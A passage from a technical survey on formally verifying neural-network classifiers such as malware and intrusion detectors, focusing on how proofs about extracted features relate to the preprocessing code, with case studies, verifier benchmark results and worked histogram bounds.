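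The meaning of a VNN-LIB query still depends on ONNX. Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of definitions that any model format must supply, including the number types and the function that each model computes. VNN-LIB can therefore stay the same when ONNX changes, but ONNX still has no formal semantics to define that function.

A working group formed in 2024 aims to provide one for a subset of the operators, under the name ONNX Safety-Related Profile (SONNX). Roy and colleagues report that the group had not announced a release date as of 2026. The talk *SONNX*, given at the design conference DATE in 2026, presented the group's initial results. Critical Software, a company in the group, is working on the semantics of operators and whole graphs.

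*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an offshoot of the project, illustrates the method. The developers write an informal description of each operator, such as addition or the sigmoid, and then define it mathematically in Why3, a platform for program proofs. They prove that a more detailed implementation matches the definition and generate C code from that implementation. The only complete network in the repository is a logistic regression.

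A finished profile would specify precisely what the network's graph means, but it would not cover the Python code that runs before the network. ONNX's *Working Groups* page assigns preprocessing and "featurization" to a separate group. George and colleagues avoid the export step by defining the network once in the proof assistant Lean and using the same graph to run and verify it. Their graph also consists of tensor operations, so a parser like the one in `features` would have to be rewritten as tensor operations or left outside the graph.

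### Program verifiers on neural-network code

Program verifiers, by contrast, can reason about loops, memory and array bounds, and they can treat the jump at a bin edge as an ordinary `if` statement. They don't need an exported graph, but the code must be in a language they support. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on their annual competition, SV-COMP, which covers C, Java and a new format called SV-LIB, but not Python. Even if the code is translated to C, the network itself remains a problem for these tools.

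*NeuroCodeBench* (2023) contained 607 properties of C code that included 32 networks. All six verifiers tested on it gave many wrong answers relative to the number of correct ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark to 912 tasks, which range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each task is a self-contained C program that gives the inputs arbitrary floating-point values, restricts them to those that satisfy the precondition, runs the code under test, and calls an error function if the postcondition fails. The verifier must decide whether any input can trigger that call.

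The property holds in 450 tasks and fails in 462, so a tool gains little by always giving the same answer. For functions of a single input, the researchers established the right answer by trying every 32-bit value. They built other networks so that the answer follows from the construction. The evidence is weaker for the remaining networks, which come from VNN-COMP. The researchers reproduced the counterexamples in C, but for the 125 tasks marked safe they had to trust network verifiers that use real-number arithmetic.

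In one evaluation, eight verifiers from SV-COMP 2024 each had 900 seconds of processor time per task. On average, they returned correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks, wrong verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Share of 912 solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 41% |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 18% |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 13% |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 5% |
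| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 4% |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 4% |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 2% |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 1% |

CBMC solved the most tasks, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong. In each of these cases, it reported a violation that doesn't exist. PeSCo made a more dangerous error ten times, reporting that a false property was proved. ESBMC had the best record among the tools that made no errors. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified for this study.

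The tools solved far fewer tasks as the code grew. The average tool correctly solved 42% of tasks on single layers, which have 2 to 10 values, but only 3% of those on control networks from VNN-COMP. No tool solved any of the 35 tasks on networks that estimate probability densities. The VNN-COMP networks in the benchmark have at most 512 neurons, while Manino and colleagues note that network verifiers can prove robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

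The comparison is not quite fair, because program verifiers solve a harder problem. They model the rounding in every floating-point operation throughout the network, which most network verifiers ignore. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to the third representable number above it.

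Library code caused trouble here too, even though it came from C's standard mathematics library rather than a large package like NumPy. In 180 tasks, the program calls functions such as the exponential, whose exact results depend on the implementation. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers complete source code for these functions. With the code from one library, MUSL, CBMC's definite answers on these tasks fell from 169 to 57. Nearly all its wrong answers disappeared, while the number of correct ones barely changed. CPAChecker went from no definite answers to 27, most of them wrong. Supplying the source of `np.histogram` might therefore make a verifier's answers more trustworthy without helping it solve more tasks.

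Later versions of the tools have not improved steadily. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers in its 2024 version, 231 in 2025 and 114 in 2026. The 2025 version also gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version gave none. The first NeuroCodeBench helped expose a faulty algorithm that had made ESBMC give 295 wrong answers before its 2024 version.

None of the 912 tasks includes preprocessing like that in `features`. SV-COMP requires each program to fit in one file, use only standard C headers and make its host configuration explicit, and the inputs in these tasks are already numbers. The verifier therefore doesn't have to handle the external library, the version differences or the file parsing. The low scores measure how well program verifiers handle the network, and a tool for the whole pipeline would also have to handle the preprocessing.

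## Verifying the network on its features alone

The simplest response to the embedding gap is to leave out the preprocessing and prove a theorem about the features alone, and there is a good case that this is enough.

Features are often easier to reason about than raw inputs. Nobody can write down which byte sequences make a file malicious, but an analyst can say that an entropy lies between 0 and 8, or that a machine sending the same request hundreds of times a second is probably attacking the server. Any verifier in VNN-COMP can also check a query about features directly, without a formal model of Python or NumPy.

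The proof also holds regardless of how a file's author tried to evade detection. If the network labels every vector in a set S "malicious", then every file whose features fall in S gets that label. Testing whether a vector is in S takes little extra computation in a running system, because the preprocessing has already computed the vector. A detector could therefore log whether the proof applies to each file.

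A counterexample to robustness is also useful, even if no file produces the counterexample's feature vector, because it means the network's decision boundary is very close to the feature vector of a real file. The developer can then retrain the network.

### A case study on malware classifiers

*Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) verified classifiers trained on BODMAS, a dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless files. Each file becomes a vector of 2,381 features. Five are continuous, such as the file's entropy, and 34 are discrete with a large range, such as counts. More than 2,000 are hashed values, and the rest include binary flags, category codes and memory sizes.

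The researchers considered whether a perturbation would mean anything in the original file. Changing a binary flag from 0 to 0.001, for example, would not. They judged the continuous and discrete features best suited to small perturbations, and scaled each perturbation to the feature's range. For a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, a 0.1% perturbation is 0.56 in either direction. They perturbed discrete features by up to 1% and continuous ones by up to 10%, because a small change in a count can affect the label more. As a baseline, they also perturbed all 2,381 features at once.

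The three networks are tiny. One has no hidden layer, and the others have a single hidden layer of 4 or 16 ReLUs. All three reach 99% accuracy. For each of 100 random test files, the verifier NNV first tried 500 random points in the box. If none changed the label, it computed a relaxation of the reachable outputs, followed by a tighter one if the first was inconclusive. The second verifier, nnenum, also starts from relaxations but can refine them until it reaches an exact answer. It certified these shares of the 100 files:

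| Features that move | Movement (share of range) | No hidden layer | 4 ReLUs | 16 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| All | 0.1% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| Discrete and continuous | 0.1% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Discrete | 1% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| Continuous | 10% | 56% | 81% | 82% |

NNV's shares matched nnenum's for the network without ReLUs and were at most seven percentage points lower for the others. On a desktop-class processor, nnenum averaged about half a second per file, and NNV between 0.17 and 1.04 seconds. NNV was slower than nnenum on the 16-ReLU network when all features moved by 0.05% or more, according to Robinette and colleagues' figures, although their text says it was faster at every setting.

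They take the difference between 19% and 96% as evidence that the choice of meaningful features matters. It probably does, but much of the difference may arise simply because fewer features move. In a linear score, the worst-case drop is the sum of the drops from each feature that moves. If "discrete" refers to the 34 features in the dataset's type list, then only 39 features move in the second case, and the other 2,342 stay fixed. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so its certified share can't be lower. The study doesn't include a test with 39 randomly chosen features, which would have separated the two explanations.

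With this scaling, if the feature that runs from 3 to 567 is a count, an interval of 0.56 on either side of its value contains no other whole number. Similarly, in the running example, the guarantee for count changes below 0.21 covers only the original histogram. But some discrete features in BODMAS run up to 4.3 billion, and 0.1% of that is more than four million.

### The same tools on images of malware

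Robinette and colleagues verified classifiers on Malimg, a dataset of 9,339 malware files drawn as greyscale images. Each byte becomes one pixel, and the code then shrinks the image to 64 by 64. The classifiers assign each image to one of 25 malware families. The perturbation is one, two or three brightness steps out of 255 on every pixel.

Preprocessing is much simpler for images made from a file's bytes. Before resizing, each pixel is one byte and the bytes vary independently, so a file can produce every combination of whole-number pixel values in a box. But changes to these values are hard to interpret. Raising a byte by one can produce a different machine instruction, and most byte strings in the box would not be working programs. After resizing, a pixel no longer corresponds to a single byte, since a one-megabyte file has about 256 bytes for each final pixel. By contrast, an analyst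 can interpret BODMAS features such as counts and entropies, but can't easily tell which combinations of them a file can have.

Of 125 images, nnenum certified 90% to 94% at a perturbation of one brightness step and 64% to 82% at three, depending on the network. These shares aren't comparable with those for BODMAS, because the perturbations have no common scale. The effect of network size is clearer in the run times. On the two networks with a convolutional layer, nnenum averaged between 11 and 44 seconds per image, while NNV needed as much as 710 seconds.

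The results also locate weaknesses that accuracy figures of 98% or 99% don't reveal, which is part of the case for this approach. At two brightness steps, NNV certified none of the five Autorun.K samples on any network, but all five Skintrim.N samples on every network, although Skintrim.N had the fewest training images.

Malware has since become a regular subject for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists MalBeWare in the regular track, which means at least half the competing teams voted to include it. Its largest network has 1.5 million parameters, about 40 times as many as the largest BODMAS network. The report doesn't describe the benchmark, but its convolutional layers and roughly 4,000 inputs suggest that it uses 64-by-64 images. NNV and nnenum finished fifth and sixth of seven tools that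 year, so the case study's run times are a poor guide to what the best verifiers can do.

*A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) supplies a detector in ONNX and queries in VNN-LIB. The detector's inputs are Boolean features based on 2-grams, which presumably record whether particular pairs of adjacent bytes occur in the file. A separate Python script extracts these features, so this benchmark's queries also exclude the preprocessing.

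### Constraints written by hand

A box around one sample describes plausible inputs only crudely. In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) instead write rules for whole classes of traffic. They believed they were the first to apply deterministic verification to neural intrusion detectors, although *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation* (2024) already lists formal verification among its keywords.

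One of their rules describes a valid TCP handshake, the three packets that open a connection. The first packet must be outgoing, carry the SYN flag and be 52 bytes long, and similar conditions apply to the other two. Further rules limit packet sizes and the gaps between packets. A property called GoodHTTP combines these rules. It requires the classifier to label as "benign" any web traffic that satisfies them all and doesn't follow too quickly on an earlier flow between the same machines. The researchers write these properties in Vehicle, a specification language that passes them to the verifier Marabou.

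They also chose features that make such rules possible. The network receives the size, timing, direction and flags of each of the first few packets, plus the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same machines. The researchers avoided summaries that depend heavily on one another, such as the mean packet size. A histogram is a summary of this kind, so part of their solution is to do less preprocessing.

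Writing the rules took many attempts, more than 40 for some properties. When Marabou returned a counterexample, a person checked whether real traffic could look like that. If it couldn't, for instance because a duration was negative, they tightened the rule and tried again. Either-or conditions also added many checks. Letting each of ten packets travel in either direction creates 2^10 = 1,024 cases, so for denial-of-service attacks the researchers kept four common patterns. These required only 16 checks but covered only about 60% of the malicious training data.

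The hand-written constraints helped with detection as well as proofs. The researchers searched for counterexamples inside the constraints and trained the network on them. On denial-of-service traffic from a dataset not used in training, the network's score rose from 0.56 to 0.91. Training for robustness in a small box around each sample raised the score only to 0.58. The constraints evidently contain information about traffic that a box doesn't. Verifying all the properties took about eight minutes for a network of 44,000 parameters. For a network of 2.8 million, verifying the GoodHTTP property alone took five and a half hours.

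The rules cover only part of the data. Flood and colleagues measured how much of their data satisfies the conditions of each property, a check that would be useful to others using this approach. In the test data, the verified attack properties covered 83% of the denial-of-service flows and 57% of the attacks on SSH, a remote login protocol. The benign properties covered 2.2% and 0.12% of harmless flows. The researchers had aimed to cover only a subset of harmless traffic, but nothing has been proved about the rest. The rules can also be wrong. The printed formula for one flooding attack ends in "benign", apparently a misprint, and a verifier checks a formula as written, whether or not it is what the researchers intended.

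Flood and colleagues also used counterexamples to study the faults of a neural network trained to detect SQL injection, an attack on databases. They let the attacker delay packets, pad them or switch on flags, but only in the attacker's own traffic. Delays fooled the neural network most easily, while flags alone never did. They count the resulting vectors as realisable traffic because they respect these limits, but do not report sending any of it over a computer network. Their companion paper, *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications* (2025), describes the gap between traffic and features as difficult to bridge.

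### Sets learned from data

Data can replace some of the expert's work. In VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark, the features are vectors that a language model computes from sentences. Each box to verify is the smallest one that contains the vectors for a sentence and many rewordings of it. The box therefore reflects what the real preprocessing does, but the vector for another rewording may fall outside it. As usual, the box also contains vectors that no sentence can produce. For the running example, this method would at best return the box of sixteen histograms.

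Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, go further and learn which inputs are probable. Their density model is an invertible network F that turns simple random noise z into realistic inputs x = F(z). The probability density of an input is

p(x) = |det J(x)| · p_noise(F⁻¹(x))

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹ and its determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches volume near x. VeriFlow's layers keep this factor the same everywhere, so one input is more probable than another exactly when its noise vector is. The most probable 90% of inputs then correspond to all noise vectors with |z1| + … + |zn| ≤ r, for some radius r. Linear constraints can express this set, and F is piecewise linear, so a verifier can take the constraints as its precondition and analyse F and the classifier together.

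If the model fits imperfectly, the user can adjust r until the set contains 90% of held-out data. This controls how much real data the set includes, but the set may also include unrealistic inputs. On handwritten digits, the researchers' tests indicated that the learned sets probably did include unrealistic images.

The experiments are at an early stage, and the published tests use only images. In the verification experiment, Marabou behaved erratically when it had to combine several networks, so the researchers replaced the intended set with a small box containing less than 1% of it. Marabou proved robustness over that box in 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate proofs around single images. The result shows that the combined query can work, but gives little indication of how much computation the full query would need.

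Histograms would add another difficulty. Because F is invertible, its set of probable inputs always has some volume, but the histograms of eight readings all lie on the flat slice h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 = 8, which has none. The learned set would therefore include vectors whose counts don't sum to 8, unless the user modelled three counts and computed the fourth.

Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces a guarantee for the whole input space with one about likely inputs. This may be acceptable for random sensor noise, but security is a harder problem because an attacker can deliberately look for an unlikely file.

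### What such a proof says about a deployed detector

A proof for a set S and a label y shows that the detector gives a file the label y if the preprocessing turns that file into a vector in S and the deployed network computes the same function as the verified model.

For the BODMAS network with 16 ReLUs, the proof covers 100 sampled files. For each file, it shows that the network correctly labels every vector whose discrete and continuous features differ from the file's by at most 0.1% of their ranges and whose other features are identical. This doesn't establish that small changes to the file can't fool the detector. Appending harmless bytes, for example, changes the file's size, entropy and byte counts together, and the proof doesn't show that the new vector is still within those limits. *Malware Detection*, a tutorial for NNV, comes close to making the broader claim. It gives appending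 harmless bytes as an example of evasion and presents verification as showing that such modifications cannot change the classification.

The running example has the same gap. When the reading 0.24 rises to 0.26, the histogram becomes (2,2,3,1), which lies outside the set of vectors within 0.21 of the original. The label stays A, but the proof about that set doesn't establish this. That would also require proving that, after preprocessing, every permitted change to the readings gives a vector in the verified set.

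## Proving a bound on the preprocessing and joining it to the network proof

Let R be the set of permitted raw inputs and S the set of feature vectors for which a verifier has proved the label. An end-to-end guarantee also requires a proof that e(r) lies in S for every r in R. This proof doesn't involve the network, so a different person can write it with a different tool, and it remains valid when the developer retrains the network.

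### Three lemmas

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, set out this plan for any program that relies on a neural network. Their program needs a function that nobody knows how to write by hand, so it calls a pipeline u(f(e(r))) instead, where u translates the network's output back into something meaningful. The goal is to prove a system property Ψ of the whole program. To get there, they choose a solution property Φ for the pipeline and a network property Ξ for the network alone, and prove three lemmas:

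1. If the program calls any function that has property Φ, the program has property Ψ.
2. If any network g has property Ξ, the pipeline u(g(e(r))) has property Φ.
3. The trained network f has property Ξ.

For a malware detector in a mail server, Ψ might be the property that the server never delivers a slightly modified copy of a known malicious file. Φ would then be the property that the pipeline labels every such copy "malicious", and Ξ that the network gives this label to every vector in S. Lemma 2 links Lemma 1, which is about ordinary code, to Lemma 3, which is a normal query for a network verifier.

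With properties of this form, Lemma 2 holds exactly when e maps R into S. If it does, any network that labels all of S correctly also labels every permitted file correctly. If some permitted file produced a vector outside S, a network could label all of S correctly and still mislabel that vector, so the lemma would be false.

Daggitt and colleagues argue that no existing kind of tool suits Lemma 2. Network verifiers can't handle discrete raw inputs or arbitrary computation in e and u. Proof assistants, which check proofs that a person writes, can handle both, but the person would have to write out and reason about a network property that is hard to interpret and may involve tens of thousands of inputs. This lack of a suitable tool is the embedding gap. Daggitt and colleagues add that users currently write each specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof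 assistant, and can only judge informally whether the three versions agree.

Their objection to proof assistants is weaker for histograms. It depends on the network property growing with the number of features, but a few lines of algebra can bound how far a histogram moves, whatever its number of bins. Proof assistants are much worse at proving Lemma 3. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified entirely in a proof assistant has a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers can handle networks with up to millions.

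### A car controller in Vehicle

Vehicle, the tool the paper is named after, automates Lemma 2 for some kinds of preprocessing. The user writes one specification in terms of the raw input, including a definition of e, and Vehicle translates it for the other tools.

The paper's example is a car in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25. The network takes the current measurement c and the previous one p, and outputs a change y in the car's sideways velocity. The system property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road.

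Daggitt and colleagues prove in Agda that the car stays on the road if the controller satisfies the following solution property Φ:

if −3.25 ≤ c ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25, then −1.25 < y + 2c − p < 1.25

The limit of 3.25 is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error. The proof is by induction on the sequence of wind changes and sensor errors, so it covers journeys of any length.

The network doesn't receive metres. The preprocessing first maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, so the network's inputs are x0 = (c + 4)/8 and x1 = (p + 4)/8. The Marabou query can mention only x0, x1 and y, so Vehicle has to eliminate c and p. It solves the two equations for the measurements, which gives c = 8x0 − 4 and p = 8x1 − 4, and substitutes these expressions throughout. The limits of ±3.25 become

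0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625

and y + 2c − p becomes y + 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. A controller can violate the property by making this expression too low or too high, so Vehicle generates two queries. In addition to the limits on x0 and x1, the queries that Daggitt and colleagues print are equivalent to these conditions:

- 16x0 − 8x1 + y ≤ 2.75
- 16x0 − 8x1 + y ≥ 5.25

If Marabou proves that neither query has a solution, the controller has property Φ. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres. An engineer who knows nothing about the network can therefore read both the specification and the counterexamples. Vehicle can also turn the specification into a loss function for training, since networks often fail to learn such a property from data alone. Training with this loss doesn't guarantee that the property holds.

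### Export to a proof assistant

Vehicle then writes an Agda file containing the specification, in which the network appears only as a named function from two numbers to one, without a definition. The file states the verified property as a fact about this function, which the proof about the car can use. Rerunning Marabou whenever Agda checks the file would be too slow, so Vehicle stores the result with a hash of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

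The Agda proof depends on Vehicle correctly reporting that the property holds. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translation into verifier queries is sound, but as of 2025 they hadn't formalised the export. They hope eventually to replace the fingerprint with a proof certificate that Agda can check.

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) extended Vehicle to export to the provers Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, each with fewer than 1,000 lines of new compiler code. They repeated the car proof in all four provers. In Rocq, they also proved a safety property of a simulated device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from five facts about a patient. The verified network property still enters these proofs as an assumption. They acknowledge that users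 must therefore also trust the Vehicle compiler, but consider a mismatch in meaning unlikely because Vehicle's language is small. Only the Agda and Rocq exports check the stored result, so Isabelle and Imandra users must make sure themselves that the network hasn't changed.

### Why Vehicle can't eliminate binned readings

*Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the elimination step in detail. VNN-LIB allows variables only for a network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler cannot declare c and p as extra variables, as it could in a query for a general-purpose solver. It must express every raw variable in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. If it finds no equation it can solve for a raw variable, it stops with an "UninvertableInput" error.

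Normalisation passes this test because it only adds and multiplies by constants. It is also quick to eliminate, because Vehicle tries to solve for a whole array before trying the individual entries. In tests on specifications with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew only in proportion to the number of inputs. When the compiler had to solve for each entry separately, robustness specifications quickly became impractical.

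Vehicle's algebra software determines which equations it can solve. Software for linear equations supports linear preprocessing, and more powerful software could support quadratic or other formulas. But no algebra software can invert binning, because the histogram (3,1,3,1) doesn't determine the eight readings.

Preprocessing that loses information can sometimes still be verified. The 2025 description of Vehicle also mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by combining the inequalities that bound it from above and below. In principle, this could handle the averaging of neighbouring pixels, which is linear but not invertible. This wouldn't work for binning, which is also non-linear because its output jumps at each bin edge. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and Daggitt and colleagues stress that Vehicle can't verify anything that Marabou doesn't support.

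Cordeiro and colleagues list Vehicle as the only tool that addresses the embedding gap. Two of Vehicle's developers, Daggitt and Komendantskaya, co-wrote that paper, but its comparison with other specification languages seems fair. However, Vehicle does not close this gap for preprocessing that uses binning.

A user can still split the work between Marabou and a hand proof. The specification can describe a set S of histograms, and Vehicle can send S to Marabou because it concerns only the network's inputs. The user then defines the binning in Rocq or Agda and proves by hand that the permitted readings always produce a histogram in S. Neither the car nor the dosing device bins its inputs, so these case studies don't test this route. Its difficulty depends on the hand proof, which is short for the three kinds of change below.

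### Shifted readings

In the running example, each reading can shift by up to δ = 0.02. The bound uses the cumulative count at each bin edge a, which is the number of readings below a. A reading below a − δ stays below a, and a reading at or above a + δ can't drop below a. So after the shift, the number of readings below a is at least the original number below a − δ and at most the original number below a + δ.

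For the eight readings, this gives three constraints:

| Edge | Fewest readings below | Most readings below | Constraint on the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 2 ≤ h1 ≤ 3 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 | h1 + h2 = 4 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 7 | 6 ≤ h1 + h2 + h3 ≤ 7 |

The four counts must also add up to 8, because no reading can leave the range from 0 to 1. The score 3h1 + 2h2 + h3 + h4 therefore equals 8 + h1 + (h1 + h2). Its lowest value is 8 + 2 + 4 = 14, which is above 13.5, so the label is always A.

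The cumulative constraints allow only the four reachable histograms among whole-number vectors. Separate intervals with a fixed total allowed six, and the two extra vectors prevented a proof. The cumulative constraints are exact whenever neighbouring edges are more than 2δ apart, because each reading can then cross at most one edge and the crossings don't affect one another. A histogram with K bins needs only K − 1 pairs of inequalities and one equation for the total.

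A person must prove the general statement only once. For each new file, a program counts the readings below a − δ and a + δ for every edge a and writes the resulting numbers into the verifier's precondition.

### Replaced readings

An attacker may be able to overwrite some readings with any value between 0 and 1, instead of moving them slightly. The shift constraints then give no useful bound, because an overwritten reading can land in any bin.

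Suppose the attacker replaces up to k readings. Removing a reading lowers one count by 1, and inserting its replacement raises one count by 1. If h is the original histogram and h′ the new one, each replacement changes the counts by at most 2 in total, so

|h′1 − h1| + |h′2 − h2| + … + |h′K − hK| ≤ 2k

The number of readings doesn't change, so the sum of the counts doesn't either.

Replacing just one reading can change the classification of the histogram (3,1,3,1). For example, changing the reading 0.10 to 0.60 lowers the score from 15 to 13. A file with counts (4,2,1,1) has a score of 12 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 18, which leaves a margin of 4.5.

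The distance bound alone isn't enough to certify this file. It allows the whole change of 2k to come out of h1, whose weight is 3, so the score could fall by 6k. For k = 1, the vector (2,2,1,1) satisfies the bound and has a score of 12. But its counts add up to only 6, so it describes a file with two readings missing.

Because the bin counts have a fixed sum, the total increase equals the total decrease, and neither can exceed k. In the worst case, k readings move from the bin with the largest weight to a bin with the smallest, so the score falls by at most k × (3 − 1) = 2k.

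| Replacements | Score guaranteed by distance alone | Score guaranteed by distance and fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 |

The threshold is 13.5, so the distance bound certifies no replacements, while the two facts together certify two. No method could certify three replacements, because moving three readings from the first bin to the third gives (1,2,4,1), whose score is 12.

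Every vector of non-negative whole numbers that satisfies both conditions is the histogram of some file with at most k replacements, so the only unreachable vectors in S are fractional. A box of separate intervals is much looser. With two replacements, each count can fall by up to 2, but not below zero, so the box includes (2,0,0,0), which has a score of only 6.

Written as plain linear inequalities, the absolute values in the distance bound require one inequality for each combination of signs, which means 16 for four bins and 2^256 for a byte histogram. Using the changes in the counts as inputs needs far fewer constraints. Each bin has one variable for the readings that leave it and another for those that enter. The readings that leave a bin can't exceed its count, the total leaving is at most k, and the total entering equals the total leaving. A linear layer in front of the network then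 computes the new counts. For 256 bins, the verifier has 512 inputs and a few hundred simple constraints.

The bound of 2k holds for a plain count of byte values, but not for every histogram in use. In Saxe and Berlin's byte-entropy histogram, replacing one byte can affect every count from four windows of 1,024 counts each, which changes the counts by up to 4 × 1,024 × 2 = 8,192. This histogram contains about four counts per byte of the file, so relative to its total, the bound is 1,024 times weaker than for the plain histogram.

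### Appended readings

Appending data changes the total, so detectors often use frequencies instead of counts, as EMBER does for its byte histogram. Suppose a file has n readings with frequencies p, and an attacker appends m readings whose own frequencies are q. The new frequencies are a weighted average:

p′ = (n·p + m·q)/(n + m)

Subtracting p gives p′ − p = m(q − p)/(n + m). Two lists of frequencies that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, which happens when they have no bins in common. Appending m readings therefore moves the frequencies by at most

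2m/(n + m)

If a verifier has proved the label for every histogram within a total distance d of the original, the guarantee covers up to n·d/(2 − d) appended readings. For a file of one million bytes and d = 0.1, that is about 52,600 bytes. EMBER's vector also records the file's size, so the verified set would have to include file sizes up to that much larger than the original.

This bound approaches 2, the largest possible distance, as m grows. With unlimited appending, the original data becomes a negligible share of the file, and the attacker can bring the frequencies as close as they like to any histogram. A guarantee against unlimited appending would require the network to give almost every histogram the same label, which would make it useless as a classifier.

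The distance bound is also looser than necessary when few readings are appended. For the file with counts (4,2,1,1), dividing the score and the threshold by 8 gives 2.25 and 1.6875, a margin of 0.5625. By the argument used for replacements, appending m readings can lower the score per reading by at most 2m/(8 + m), which certifies three appended readings but not four. The bound is loose because its worst case takes frequency only from the first bin, whereas appending dilutes every bin by the same factor.

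A more precise lemma uses this dilution by requiring each frequency to keep at least n/(n + m) of its original value and the frequencies to sum to 1. These conditions describe exactly the possible weighted averages, using one inequality per bin and one equation. The lowest score comes from appending readings with weight 1, which gives (18 + m)/(8 + m). This is about 1.71 for six appended readings and 1.67 for seven, so the lemma certifies six, and a seventh can actually change the label.

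### Working backwards from the label

In all these proofs, the user first bounds the reachable histograms, and the verifier then checks the label on the resulting set. A proof can also start with the network. A tool first describes the label's preimage, which is the set of feature vectors that receive that label, and the user then checks that the reachable histograms lie inside it.

In the running example, the preimage of label A is the set of vectors with 3h1 + 2h2 + h3 + h4 > 13.5. The four reachable histograms have scores of 14 or 15, so all four are in it. The vector (2,1,3,2), which made the proof using intervals with a fixed total fail, is outside the preimage, but this doesn't matter because no permitted readings produce it.

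Computing a label's exact preimage under a real network is intractable, so tools approximate it. A proof can rely on an under-approximation because it contains only vectors that receive the label. An over-approximation may also include vectors with other labels, so showing that it contains all the reachable histograms does not prove that they receive the label.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, compute under-approximations of the preimage with a tool called PREMAP2. It first bounds the network's output from below by a linear function of the inputs. Wherever this function is high enough to imply the label, the network must give that label. The first region may be small, so PREMAP2 uses branch and bound on unstable ReLUs to cover more of the preimage. The result is a collection of regions, each with its own linear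 inequalities. Random sampling estimates how much of the preimage the regions cover, but the guarantee for vectors inside them doesn't depend on the samples.

An over-approximation is useful if it covers the wrongly labelled vectors instead, because the label is proved when every reachable histogram lies outside it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, a method that bounds the set of wrongly labelled vectors with linear inequalities. In the running example, the score equals 8 + 2h1 + h2 when the counts add up to 8, so every wrongly labelled vector has 2h1 + h2 ≤ 5.5. For the reachable histograms, 2h1 + h2 is 6 or 7, so the label is proved.

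Working backwards is useful when many files or several kinds of attack need checking. The slow analysis of the network doesn't depend on how far readings can move or how many an attacker can replace, so the developer can reuse it. If only a few histograms are reachable, a program can test each one against the stored regions. Larger sets still require the lemmas above. The replacement lemma, for example, gives the lowest value of any linear expression after k replacements, which is enough to check a region one inequality at a time. But a set of histograms may span several regions without fitting inside any of them, and proving that the regions together cover it is harder.

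PREMAP2 is also designed to cover as much volume as possible, so a fixed total causes the same problem as for VeriFlow. Its regions could cover 90% of the box and still miss most of the valid histograms, unless the user again models three counts and computes the fourth from them.

Scale is the main practical limit. Kotha and colleagues report bounds 2,500 times tighter than earlier ones on a control problem, and their method is now part of α,β-CROWN. But Björklund and colleagues point out that approximations that repeatedly divide the input space, as INVPROP's do, scale poorly beyond a few dimensions. PREMAP2 splits on ReLUs instead, which lets it handle convolutional networks. Its experiments on these networks test whether the label stays the same under any change to the pixels in a small patch of an image. Those pixels vary independently, so the permitted inputs form a box, and the experiments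 don't show how well the method would work on the dependent counts of a histogram.

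## Encoding the preprocessing inside the verified model

The lemmas in the previous section are short, but a person has to find and prove a new one for each kind of preprocessing and each kind of change. A third approach leaves that work to the verifier. The user encodes the preprocessing as constraints or extra layers in front of the network, and states the precondition on the raw input. A proof then covers both e and f. If the property fails, the counterexample is a set of readings, which the user can run through the real code.

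### Bins as integer constraints

Mixed integer programming can describe bins with the same 0-or-1 switches that it uses for unstable ReLUs. In the running example, each reading r gets four switches, x1 to x4, one per bin:

- x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 = 1
- 0.25·x2 + 0.5·x3 + 0.75·x4 ≤ r ≤ 0.25·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.75·x3 + x4

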